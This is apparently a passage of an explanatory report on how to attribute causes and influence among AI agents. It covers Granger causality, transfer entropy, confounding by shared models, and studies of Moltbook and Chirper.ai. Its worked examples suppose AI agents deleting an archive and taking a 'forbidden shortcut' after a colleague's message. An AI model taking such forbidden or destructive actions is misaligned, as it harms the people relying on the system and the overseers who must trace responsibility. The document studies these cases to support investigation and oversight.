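Call a link sound if the earlier event really did affect the later one. Suppose a chain from a first post to a final outcome has five links, and an investigator judges each to be sound with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole chain is then sound with probability:

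0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The whole chain is probably false, even though each link is likely. Its probability drops below one half at the fourth link. For the whole chain to reach 0.8, each link would need a probability of about 0.96, and evidence such as a stated reason will seldom justify a probability that high.

When each of five links has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the probability that the whole chain is correct depends on how their errors are related. If the only possible error is a misunderstanding of the logs that would invalidate all five links at once, the chain's probability is also 0.8. If the errors are spread so that at least one link is always wrong, the probability is 0. If we don't know how the errors are related, the probability could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

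A second route between two events makes it more likely that one contributed to the other. In the archive example, A's mistake could have reached D's deletion through B's recommendation or through C's list. Each route has two links, each with a probability of 0.8, so the probability that a given route is sound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the links are independent, the probability that at least one route is sound is 1 − 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.87. The investigator can therefore be fairly confident that A's post contributed to the deletion, even without knowing whether it did so through B or C.

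Even if each event in a chain caused the next, the outcome may not have depended on the first event. In the story of the bodyguard, the antidote neutralised the poison, but the assassin had added the poison only because the antidote was there, so the target would have survived without the antidote.

### What a trace recovers and what it misses

When the records are good, a trace gives the order of events, the routes information could have taken, the places where agents reused one another's content, and the first recorded appearance of an idea. This can be enough to reject a popular explanation. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same text often appears in many posts, which looks like an idea spreading from agent to agent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched about 700,000 posts for messages that urge other agents to pass them on, and narrowed these down to about 2,000 posts by some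 400 authors. In each group of similar posts, one or a few agents had written most or all of the posts, and other agents had reposted little.

The first recorded appearance of an idea may not be its origin. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six viral topics on the same network back to the agents that first posted about them. For four of the topics, those agents posted at irregular times or the topic faded sharply after the site restarted, either of which suggests human involvement. The platform's design had prompted a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Posting times are only indirect evidence of a human operator, but if there was one, whatever the operator typed came before the first post and is not in the site's records.

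Lamport gives an early example of an unrecorded channel. Someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. No method that uses only the system's own events can correct this. Among agents, the unrecorded channel might be a file outside the logged folders or a person who supervises two of them.

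Omissions are harder to trace, because a diagram of recorded events leaves them out. D's failure to check the board again before deleting the archive may matter more than anything in the table. An investigator can add "D checks the board again" as a variable with the value 0, but could do the same for countless other things that didn't happen. Choosing this one requires a standard for what D should have done, which has to come from D's instructions or ordinary practice.

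The arrows also don't show how causes combine, so two different sets of instructions for D can produce the same trace graph. If D's instructions were to delete every folder on C's list, B's recommendation made no difference. If they were to delete a listed folder only when a colleague had recommended it, the list and the recommendation were both necessary.

The graph also doesn't show shared causes that left no entry in the records. For instance, if B and C run on the same language model, they may propose the same deletion regardless of what they have read from each other.

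## Separating influence from shared causes

If C got the idea of deleting a folder from B's post, removing the post would have prevented C's proposal, but if the idea came only from the model they both run on, C would have made the proposal anyway.

### The same model or the same prompt

Agents that share a model can agree without any contact between them. Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, each post a certain warning in 90 per cent of runs, whatever the other does. Both post or both stay silent in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of runs, which could be mistaken for close coordination. However, B posts at the same 90 per cent rate whether or not A does. Comparing B's behaviour with and without A's post can therefore distinguish a shared cause from influence when that cause is the same in every run.

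The comparison fails when the shared cause varies. Suppose that in half of all runs the prompt given to both agents contains a phrase that suggests a certain idea. With the phrase, each agent posts the idea with probability 0.6, and without it with probability 0.1. Neither agent reads the other. In 1,000 runs we would expect:

| | Runs | A posts | Both post | Only B posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase present | 500 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
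| Phrase absent | 500 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 350 | 185 | 165 |

B posts in 185 of the 350 runs in which A posts (53 per cent) and in 165 of the other 650 (25 per cent). An investigator who doesn't know about the phrase would conclude that A's post doubles the chance of one from B. If the investigator instead forces A to post in every run, the phrase is still present in only half of them, so B posts in 300 + 50 = 350 runs, or 35 per cent, the same as without the intervention. Unlike a post that A makes on its own, a forced post is no evidence that the phrase was in the prompt.

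Knowing that A always acts first would not change any of these numbers. Knowing which runs contained the phrase does help, because B posts in 60 per cent of the runs with it and 10 per cent of the runs without it, whether or not A has posted. But if the investigator's record of the phrase is wrong in a fifth of runs, controlling for it leaves most of the false influence in place. Among runs marked as containing the phrase, B posts in 58 per cent of cases when A has posted and 42 per cent when A hasn't. Among runs marked as lacking it, the figures are 40 and 15 per cent.

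### Similar agents that choose to read one another

Agents on a social network may choose to follow agents like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. This can create the same false appearance of influence even when no two agents share a prompt. Suppose each agent has its own prompt, which contains the phrase with probability one half, independently of the others. If two agents are picked at random, the second posts 35 per cent of the time whether or not the first does. But if agents follow only those with the same kind of prompt, then among pairs linked by a follow, the second agent again posts 53 per cent of the time when the first does and 25 per cent when it doesn't.

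Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that the problem is general. Suppose agent i follows agent j. Write X for an agent's hidden traits and Y(t) for its behaviour at step t. Their causal diagram has these arrows:

- X(i) → Y(i, t) and X(j) → Y(j, t), at every step: traits affect behaviour
- X(i) → tie ← X(j): the traits of both affect whether i follows j
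- Y(i, t−1) → Y(i, t), and likewise for j: behaviour carries over
- Y(j, t−1) → Y(i, t): influence, which is possible only if i follows j

Even without the last arrow, j's earlier behaviour would still predict i's later behaviour. What j did is evidence about j's traits. Because i follows j, j's traits are evidence about i's traits, which affect what i does next. The two agents' traits are related in this way because the tie is a "collider", meaning a common effect of two causes, in this case i's traits and j's traits. Causes that are unrelated in the whole population become related among cases selected for their common effect, and studying only linked pairs makes that selection.

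Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of observational data can separate influence from hidden similarity in this diagram. Adjusting for i's own past behaviour doesn't close the route, and neither does adding a third agent or assuming that every relationship is linear. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives an example of why adjusting for past behaviour is not enough. Two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat soon gains weight and Lee does too some months later, so it looks as if Pat influenced Lee. Adjusting for their weights when they met doesn't correct this, because those weights don't reveal the injuries.

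Christakis and Fowler (2007) proposed a way around the problem in a study of obesity among friends. In some friendships, i names j as a friend but j doesn't name i. They argued that if j's weight predicts i's better than i's predicts j's, the difference is evidence of influence, because similarity should be the same in both directions.

Two people needn't be each other's closest match, as Ogburn shows with the same students. Pat's closest match is Lee, the only other injured runner Pat knows, so Pat names Lee. But Lee goes to a support group and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury and is therefore a closer match than Pat.

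Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument in a simulation with no influence. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait between 0 and 1 and tended to know people with similar values. Each person named one friend, preferring acquaintances whose trait was near the middle of the range. The trait affected both the starting level of a person's outcome and how fast it grew. Over 5,000 simulated networks, the difference between the regression coefficients for the two directions was positive about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about half for an unbiased test. The asymmetry arose because the people named differed systematically from the people naming them, and because the relationship between the trait and the outcome varied across the trait's range.

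### Mutual influence seen only through averages

When agents influence one another and the investigator has only group averages to work with, even the form of the dependence can be impossible to recover. Suppose each agent in a team has an assignment with some level of urgency, and consider two accounts of how many posts it writes per hour:

- Influence: posts = own urgency + 0.5 × the team's average number of posts
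- Alerts: posts = own urgency + the team's average urgency

In the alerts account, the agents ignore one another, but a central system sends everybody more alerts when the team's work is more urgent. If three agents have urgencies of 2, 4 and 6, the influence equation makes their average output 4 plus half of itself, which is 8. Each agent adds half of that average to its own urgency, so they write 6, 8 and 10 posts. The alerts equation adds the average urgency, 4, to each agent's urgency and gives the same numbers. The two equations always give the same results because average output under the influence equation is twice average urgency, so half of average output equals average urgency.

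Data from more teams would not help distinguish the two accounts, but an intervention would. If someone silenced the third agent, the other two would drop to 3.5 and 5.5 posts under the influence account and stay at 6 and 8 under the alerts account.

The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993 because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously and trying to work out which causes the other to move. According to Shalizi and Thomas's summary of his result, researchers generally can't determine how much individuals depend on their group's average without strong assumptions about the form of the equations, and sometimes not even with them. Dated records of individual actions avoid the need for group averages, but hidden similarities between individuals can still be mistaken for influence.

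### The size of the error in human data

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. They used 46 characteristics to match people whose friends had adopted the service with similar people whose friends hadn't, and compared how often each group later adopted it. They concluded that methods without such matching overestimated peer influence by 300 to 700 per cent, and that similarity between friends explained more than half of the apparent contagion. But matching can account only for recorded characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas point out that the part credited to contagion may still include hidden similarity, in which case the overestimate is even larger.

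Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied a standard method for detecting peer effects to acne, headaches and height, which friends can hardly pass on to one another. They found apparent peer effects in all three, but the effects shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the friends' shared environment. Ogburn thinks this adjustment may be a good solution when the shared environments are known and clearly bounded, such as neighbourhoods, but often nobody knows which communities matter or who belongs to them.

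One could run a similar test with AI agents by taking pairs that eventually followed each other and applying the method to their behaviour from before either could read the other. If the method finds influence there, it is detecting something other than influence.

### Remedies without an experiment

The surest remedy is to randomize what each agent reads. When that isn't possible, the best option is usually to measure the hidden traits. Shalizi and Thomas show that it is enough to measure either the traits that affect behaviour or those that affect who follows whom. They call a full list of relevant causes Utopian for human beings, but it is more realistic for AI agents, since an operator may be able to list every agent's model, prompt and tools. Even a fairly good list can still leave a lot of false influence, as the example of the inaccurate record shows.

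Shalizi and Thomas also suggest ignoring the ties altogether. The analyst splits the agents at random into two halves and tests whether one half's past behaviour helps predict what the other half does next, beyond what the other half's own past already predicts. The analyst repeats this with many random splits and averages the results. Because the method never selects linked pairs, agents' preference for similar company can't produce a false signal. They warn, however, that the method may have very little power to detect real influence. A prompt that reaches everyone can also still produce a false signal, as in the earlier example, where A's post predicts B's although no tie connects them.

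Researchers could also work out how strong an association similarity alone could produce, so that any stronger association would have to involve influence. Shalizi and Thomas leave this to future research, and show that in a simple linear model hidden traits can produce a regression coefficient of any size. They also consider using clusters in the network as a stand-in for the hidden trait, which might reduce the error but generally wouldn't remove it.

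A comparison agent may be more practical. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Elwert and Christakis (2008) that adds a third person who resembles the subject as much as the suspected influencer does but can't have influenced the subject. The subject's association with that person shows how much similarity accounts for, and any stronger association with the suspected influencer is presumably due to influence. If AI agent B is suspected of influencing agent A, the third party could be another copy of B, with the same model and prompt, whose posts A never saw.

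### What the Chirper.ai studies can show

Chirper.ai is a social network whose users are all AI agents. A person writes each agent a short description, or backstory, and the agent then posts and follows others by itself. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents over about a year, and measured how similar any two agents' posts were in content. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents that already posted similar things. Similarity between linked agents then grew about sixfold over a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so matching backstories can't be the whole explanation.

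This makes it quite likely that agents chose to connect with similar agents, but it is weaker evidence that they then influenced one another. Agents without backstories still run on the platform's models, and a change of model could make all agents more similar, whether or not they were linked. The growth in similarity would be more convincing alongside the same measurement for pairs that never followed each other. Ties between similar agents may also last longer, in which case the oldest ties would connect the most similar agents even if no agent had changed. Hashemi and Macy call the result "consistent with social influence" and the work descriptive.

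Predicting agents' political leanings from their backstories alone gave an accuracy score of 64.2 out of 100, and adding the posts and opinions of each agent's neighbours raised it to 69.2. We would expect this improvement if neighbours influence one another, but also if like-minded agents become neighbours.

In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tried harder to separate the two explanations. Their main sample had about 20,000 agents and 1.5 million posts from the same platform. Each week, a language model scored every agent's writing from 0 (coded as masculine) to 100 (coded as feminine). One statistical model estimated whether new follows tended to link agents with similar scores. Another estimated whether an agent's score moved towards the previous week's average among the agents it followed.

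Agents preferred to follow similar agents before there was clear evidence of influence. In weeks 1 to 8, a difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5 per cent. In weeks 17 to 32, agents weakly preferred to follow *dissimilar* ones, and towards the end of the year they again preferred similar ones. Estimated influence was near zero or insignificant at the start, positive and significant in weeks 33 to 48, and uncertain after that.

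The influence model removes fixed differences between agents, such as a constant backstory, and anything that affects all agents in the same week. It can't rule out a hidden cause that changes over time for only some agents. The platform ran on a pool of several models, and Fadaei and colleagues report that it switched between model variants around July 2023. That switch came months before the weeks in which they found influence, but they had no control over other changes to the platform. They also ran a version with instrumental variables, which uses only the part of the neighbours' scores that comes from a source assumed to affect the agent only through those scores. Its results agreed with those of the main version in weeks 33 to 48, which strengthens the case for modest influence in that period if the assumption holds.

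### What the Moltbook studies can show

On Moltbook, agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) measured how similar an agent's 20 posts before and 20 posts after commenting on a post were to that post. The average change in similarity was about zero. It was much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. This comparison allows for topics everyone was discussing at the time.

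The researchers also tested whether agents moved towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most votes. The movement was no greater than when they shuffled the votes among each agent's posts. They call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that an agent's output comes from its underlying model or initial prompt.

The evidence against a large, lasting effect on what agents write about is fairly good. A smaller effect could have gone undetected, because agents may comment on a post when their own recent posts happen to be on the same topic. Their later posts would then tend to drift away from that topic, and an average change of zero could hide a slight pull towards it. The result also doesn't cover posts that agents read without commenting on, or a single action taken in response to a message, which is what someone investigating a deleted file cares about. The suggestion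 about models and prompts is an inference from the lack of change, since nobody varied either one.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the activity of 148,000 Moltbook agents in the network's first month and reached a different conclusion about votes. Among 9,214 agents with a written persona and enough posts, 71 per cent wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

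But agents' output was already moving away from their personas, whatever votes they received. Average similarity fell from 0.509 on their first day to 0.476 by the seventh. A platform-wide craze could also have lowered similarity. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 posts for a token-trading scheme, 96 per cent of that day's total. An agent whose most popular post came before that date could show a sharp drop in similarity just by joining in. The craze might have spread from agent to agent, or many owners might have given the same instruction. Li and colleagues' shuffled votes help guard against such trends, which a simple before-and-after comparison does not. Their result therefore deserves more weight, although the two studies measured different kinds of change.

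Feng and colleagues also describe conflict as contagious. When a thread's opening post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7 per cent of the comments were hostile, against 3.6 per cent otherwise. Heated subjects alone could produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of threads concern a heated subject, and that half of the opening posts and a fifth of the comments in those threads are hostile. In all other threads, 1.5 per cent of opening posts and 3 per cent of comments are hostile. Then 13.8 per cent of comments would be hostile in threads with hostile openings, and 3.4 per cent in the rest, even if no comment responded to the opening's tone.

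The large samples in these studies do not reduce such errors, and they may also contain less information than their size suggests. Ogburn gives a formula for how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth when estimating an average. If 20,000 agents each have a correlation of 0.01 with every other agent, they are worth 20,000 / (1 + 19,999 × 0.01), or about 100 independent agents. A widely shared model or prompt could easily create a correlation of that size.

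### Why dispositions and interaction need to be studied together

Explaining an outcome may require both a shared model and influence between agents, which have so far been treated as rival explanations. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) compare the question to an old dispute in psychology over whether people's behaviour comes from their character or their situation. Agents built on language models start with dispositions from training, including social ones, and then adapt to what they read. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of agents developed a collective bias although the agents had none individually. They conclude that studying agents one at a time, or the interaction alone, will miss such effects, and call for causal methods that allow for interference, where an intervention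 on one agent changes the outcomes of others.

This matters for attribution because the shares may not add up. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut with these probabilities:

| | No message from a colleague | Message recommending the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the disposition | 5% | 5% |
| Model with the disposition | 5% | 60% |

For an agent that has both the colleague's message and the original model, removing the message lowers the probability of the behavior by 55 points, and so does replacing the model. An investigator who varies only the message will attribute the behavior to the colleague, and one who varies only the model will attribute it to training. Both effects are real, but the question of how much of the 55 points is due to the model alone has no answer.

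Influence can also be mistaken for a disposition. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people with the same fixed trait tended to be linked, and each person's initial choice was set by a coin toss. At each step, one person was selected and nearly always copied a random neighbour's choice. The trait had no effect on anybody's choice, yet a clear association between the two soon appeared, and it reversed direction within a single run. If agents mostly read others that run on the same model, a habit that spread by copying could look like a property of the model.

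## Estimating influence from behaviour over time

When investigators have long records of agents' behaviour but cannot experiment on the agents, they can look for influence by forecasting. If A's past actions help to predict B's next action better than B's past actions alone, A may be influencing B. Without B's past in the forecast, a habit of B's could look like a response to A.

### Granger causality

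The economist Clive Granger turned this comparison into a statistical test in 1969. A "Granger-causes" B if a forecast of B from both agents' pasts beats a forecast from B's past alone. The usual version fits two linear equations that look back k steps:

B(t) = b1·B(t−1) + ... + bk·B(t−k) + e(t)

B(t) = c1·B(t−1) + ... + ck·B(t−k) + d1·A(t−1) + ... + dk·A(t−k) + f(t)

Here e and f are the forecasting errors without and with A's past. The score compares their sizes:

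G(A→B) = ln( variance of e / variance of f )

If A's past doesn't help, the variances are equal and the score is zero.

In the earlier example, agents a and b each keep half of their own departure from their usual level and add 0.4 of the other's. If an independent random disturbance with variance 1 also hits each agent at every step, a forecast of b from both agents' pasts has an error variance of 1. A forecast from b's past alone has an error variance of about 1.20, so G(a→b) = ln 1.20, or about 0.18.

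This score depends on how unpredictable a is, as well as on how strongly b responds to it. If a had no random disturbances of its own and only reacted to b, you could work out exactly what a had done from a long record of b. The record of a would then add nothing, and the score would be zero even though the immediate effect of a on b would still be 0.4.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, makes the same comparison without assuming linear equations. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

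H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. The transfer entropy from A to B is the amount by which A's past reduces the uncertainty about B's next action:

T(A→B) = H( B(t+1) | B's past ) − H( B(t+1) | B's past and A's past )

Suppose A posts at random in half of all steps. B posts 90 per cent of the time after a post from A and 10 per cent of the time after silence. B's next action has 1 bit of uncertainty without A's record. Knowing whether A just posted reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.53 bits.

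### What the data must be like

Both measures assume that each agent keeps the same policy throughout the record, which is false if an agent learns during that time. Neither can rule out a shared cause that affects A one step before it affects B.

Transfer entropy estimates also require more steps than many runs contain. If each action is either a post or silence, the last two steps of A and B can form 16 patterns, and the last five can form 1,024. When each pattern appears only a few times, chance regularities look like predictability and raise the estimate. Two agents that toss fair coins and ignore each other have a true transfer entropy of zero, but estimates that use 100 steps and look back two will average about 0.1 bits. The usual check is to shuffle A's record many times and see whether the real estimate is clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

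The investigator also has to choose how far back to look. If B takes three steps to respond to a message from A, a forecast that uses only the last step may miss A's influence. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend stating the time lag and reporting at least one alternative.

When actions are continuous, the size of the transfer entropy may mean very little. Suppose B copies a number that A picks at random between 0 and 1. If the log records one binary digit of each number, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. With ten digits, it is 10 bits. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) proves that the exact value is infinite in a broad class of such cases.

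### Two failures with coin flips

Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin at every step, and C is a mediator that steps in only when they have just disagreed. C's next action is then the exclusive-or of their last actions, which is 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. A's last action alone leaves C's next action at even odds, because B is as likely to have agreed with A as not, so the transfer entropy from A is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Given B's last action, however, A's determines C's next action, so A contributes 1 − 0 = 1 bit. An investigator who checked the agents one at a time would conclude that neither influences C, although changing either agent's action alone would always have changed C's.

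Suppose one coin flip decides what both A and B do, so they always act alike, and C copies them. Either A's or B's action alone gives 1 bit of information about C's next action, but it adds nothing if the other's action is already known.

| Information about C's next action | C steps in when A and B disagree | A and B act alike and C copies |
|---|---|---|
| From A alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| From B alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
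| Added by A when B's action is known | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Added by B when A's action is known | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| From both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Including B in the forecast reveals A's influence on the mediator but hides it when A and B act alike. An investigator can compute the score with and without B, but even together the two scores can't show whether C copied A or B when A and B act alike, because the records would be identical either way. With ten agents, an investigator measuring A's influence on C can include any combination of the other eight, which gives 256 possible scores for a single pair.

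### Why transfer entropy is not a flow

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue in *Information Flows?* that reading a transfer entropy of 1 bit as one bit of information travelling from A to B can both overestimate flow and underestimate influence. The mediator is a case of underestimated influence.

Their example of overestimated flow has two agents. Suppose A flips a fair coin at each step, and D switches its action if A's last flip was 1 and repeats it otherwise. D's next action is at even odds given D's own past, but certain once A's last flip is also known, so the transfer entropy from A to D is 1 bit. Yet A's last flip alone doesn't help predict D's next action either. The bit comes only from combining A's flip with D's last action, so it can't have travelled from A to D.

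For attribution, the score of 1 bit still correctly indicates that A influenced D, because D would have acted differently if A's coin had come up the other way. But it would be a mistake to add such scores up along a route or divide them among agents. James and colleagues also object to network diagrams built from these pairwise scores, because an arrow between two agents can't represent a dependence that involves three or more.

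Intrinsic transfer entropy, a proposed correction to transfer entropy, leaves out information that variables provide only in combination. According to *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017), if the two measures are equal, no such combined effect is present. For D, transfer entropy would be 1 bit and intrinsic transfer entropy would be 0 bits.

Riedl and Rosas divide the information that several agents carry about an outcome into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one agent, redundant information from any of several, and synergistic information only from several together. The information is entirely synergistic in the mediator example and entirely redundant in the copying example.

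In mixed cases, the amounts of redundancy and synergy depend on how they are defined, because two agents give four unknown amounts but only three equations. Suppose A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to recommend deleting a file, and C deletes it only if both recommend it. Together, A's and B's actions carry 0.81 bits of information about C's action, and each alone carries 0.31. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also use a definition that measures synergy as how much one could reveal about C's action without revealing anything about A's action alone or B's alone, which gives 0.31 bits.

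### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies this approach to groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

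Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. If ten agents' guesses must add up to 64 and each agent repeatedly guesses the midpoint of the remaining range, they all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9 and 7, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 90 and 70. The average guess must now be between 6 and 7, so the group can reach the target only if some agents guess differently from others, for example if four guess 7 and six guess 6.

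Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had a persona and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do. Write V(t) for the group's error in round t, X1(t) to X10(t) for how far each agent was from an equal share of the target, and I(X;Y) for the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X. The score is:

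I( V(t); V(t+1) ) − [ I( X1(t); V(t+1) ) + ... + I( X10(t); V(t+1) ) ]

A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. If all ten agents moved together and each one's guess fully predicted whether the next error would be high or low, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Another measure tests for synergy within pairs by calculating how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about both agents' next guesses.

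As controls, Riedl recomputed the measures after shuffling guesses between agents and after shuffling blocks of rounds. Riedl also checked the results by removing steady trends from each agent's guesses and by comparing the groups with simulated agents that guess the midpoint.

On the group-error measure, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed a test that 5 per cent should pass by chance. The evidence on this measure therefore comes from pooling the groups, and the pooled tests were significant in all three conditions. More groups passed on the pairwise measure, but which condition showed synergy depended on the analysis:

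| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value with guesses sorted into three levels and steady trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value with three levels and midpoint-guessing agents as the baseline | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

A low p-value is evidence of synergy. The plain and persona groups show this evidence when steady trends are removed, but the theory-of-mind groups don't. The pattern reverses when the baseline is agents that guess the midpoint. Riedl regards the midpoint baseline as the stricter test and attributes the p-value of 0.991 to sparse data. That may be right, but the result changes too much with the baseline to support a precise claim about how much synergy each prompt produced.

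Riedl found a clearer difference when testing how well three agents together predict the group's next error. They predicted it significantly only in the theory-of-mind condition, where the best pair predicted it about as well as all three. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. In a separate analysis, groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, though neither predicted success by itself.

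Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment can show that the prompts changed how the groups behaved, but not which agent influenced which. As in Arthur's bar, the agents affect one another only through a single public signal, which makes all ten adjust at once. Riedl makes no claim about causal direction beyond the order of events in time. Riedl and Rosas likewise warn that synergy in observed behaviour may differ from synergy under intervention.

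### Finding causes of group outcomes with CAMO

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMO*, combine forecasting with experiments. Their program looks for the causes of a group-level outcome in a simulated society of language-model agents, such as how polarised opinions become. It needs a simulator that it can rerun, logs of many past runs and a description of the outcome. It then works in four stages:

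1. Language models read background texts on the subject and propose possible causes, including rival accounts.
2. They turn each proposal into a quantity that the program can compute from the logs, such as a ratio, a rolling average or a measure of network structure.
3. The program adds a candidate if it improves the forecast of the outcome, and drops any candidate that the others make redundant.
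4. A causal discovery algorithm draws arrows between the remaining variables. Where the records leave an arrow's direction open, the program runs pairs of simulations from the same starting state, with the same random seeds and one variable changed.

If the experiments contradict the account that guided the search, the program revises it and starts again.

In the third stage, with Y for the outcome and V for the variables chosen so far, the program adds candidate Z if:

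H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, Z) > τ

where τ is a small threshold, zero by default. The aim is to find the "Markov boundary", the smallest set of variables that leaves nothing else useful for predicting the outcome.

Both coin-flip failures can affect this stage. If the outcome is the exclusive-or of two variables, neither improves the forecast when added before the other, so the program would miss both unless a language model had proposed their disagreement as a candidate. If two variables are exact copies, each makes the other redundant, and the pruning rule in the paper's proof, as written, would drop both. A program that pruned variables one at a time would keep one copy, but not necessarily the real cause.

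Yu and colleagues first tested CAMO on a simulated food-delivery platform whose causes they had built in. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, CAMO found both variables in the true boundary and no irrelevant ones. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for recovering the causal arrows, against 0.85 for the best rival and 0.26 for the best purely statistical method. With four other language models, it scored between 0.74 and 0.93.

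Most of this success seems to come from the background knowledge. In a version that used GPT-5 mini, removing the stages that propose causes from texts cut the score for finding the boundary from 0.80 to zero. Removing the experiments left that score at 0.80 but raised the number of corrections the diagram needed from 5 to 10. Food delivery is a familiar subject, and the program may do worse on a system that little has been written about.

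The researchers also used two simulated societies, Smallville and AgentSociety, where nobody knows the true causal diagram. They checked whether the interventions that CAMO ranked highest really changed the outcome. An average of three of its top five changed the outcome in each case (coordination, polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages), compared with 1.3 to 2.5 for the best rival.

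CAMO assumes that each experiment changes only the variable it targets. It can miss a shared cause that isn't recorded in the logs and can't be computed from them, and its findings apply only to the simulator. It also reduces each run to one row of summary figures, so it can suggest what tends to make opinions polarise but not which agent's post polarised them in a particular run.

### Choosing candidates for an experiment

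Forecasting is most useful for deciding which experiments to run first. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs. At 200 runs per pair, testing all of them would take 18,000 runs, while testing a shortlist of five would take 1,000. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, an average of about 4.5 of the 90 pairs would pass a forecasting test even if no agent influenced any other, so the shortlist will probably include some false leads, which the experiments can identify.

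Leaving a real influence off the list is worse than including a false one, because the omitted influence won't be tested. The investigator should compute each score with and without the other agents' past behaviour, and keep any pair that scores well either way. If several agents always act alike, the experiment should change them together first and then separately. An agent whose behaviour hardly ever varies belongs on the list whatever its score, since forecasting can't detect its influence even if every other agent depends on it.

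These methods suit long records of a few agents with stable policies and simple actions. They are of little use for a single 30-step run in which agents exchange long messages. A trace of what each agent had read is a better source of candidate causes in such a run.

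## Experiments that change what agents see

The surest way to distinguish agent A's influence on agent B from the effect of a prompt they share is to choose at random which of A's warnings B reads. With AI agents, this is easy for a single reader but much harder when the readers also read one another.

### Changing one message

An experiment on one agent and one message takes four steps:

1. Save everything B had in its context just before it acted.
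2. Make a second version that differs only in A's message.
3. Have B respond many times to each version, starting afresh each time.
4. Compare how often B takes the action in question.

Suppose B recommends deletion in 160 of 200 responses when its context contains A's warning, and in 60 of 200 when it doesn't. The warning then raises the rate by 50 percentage points, give or take about 8. B's model, instructions and the rest of its context stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference. The 400 responses are independent, since B starts each one with no memory of the others. But they all concern one situation, and B might react differently to the same warning if the disk were nearly empty.

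In the second version, removing the warning may leave other posts replying to something that isn't there. Replacing it with a neutral post avoids this, but the experiment then compares the warning with a neutral post rather than with no post.

Agents may also change their answers just because they are asked again. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes a way to control for this. The researchers present an estimate as the model's own earlier answer, then show it a peer's estimate. Four versions of the peer's message give the same number in neutral, confident, hesitant or long-winded wording. A fifth version leaves out the peer and only asks the model to reconsider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model moves from 40 to 50 per cent after reading a peer's estimate of 70, but moves to 46 when only asked to reconsider. Then only 4 of the 10 points are due to the peer's message.

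### Influence as a shift in probabilities

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a single number. For two agents, the influence of A's action a on B is:

influence = Σ p(b | a, s) × ln( p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ), summed over B's possible actions b

p(b | s) = Σ p(b | a′, s) × p(a′ | s), summed over A's possible actions a′

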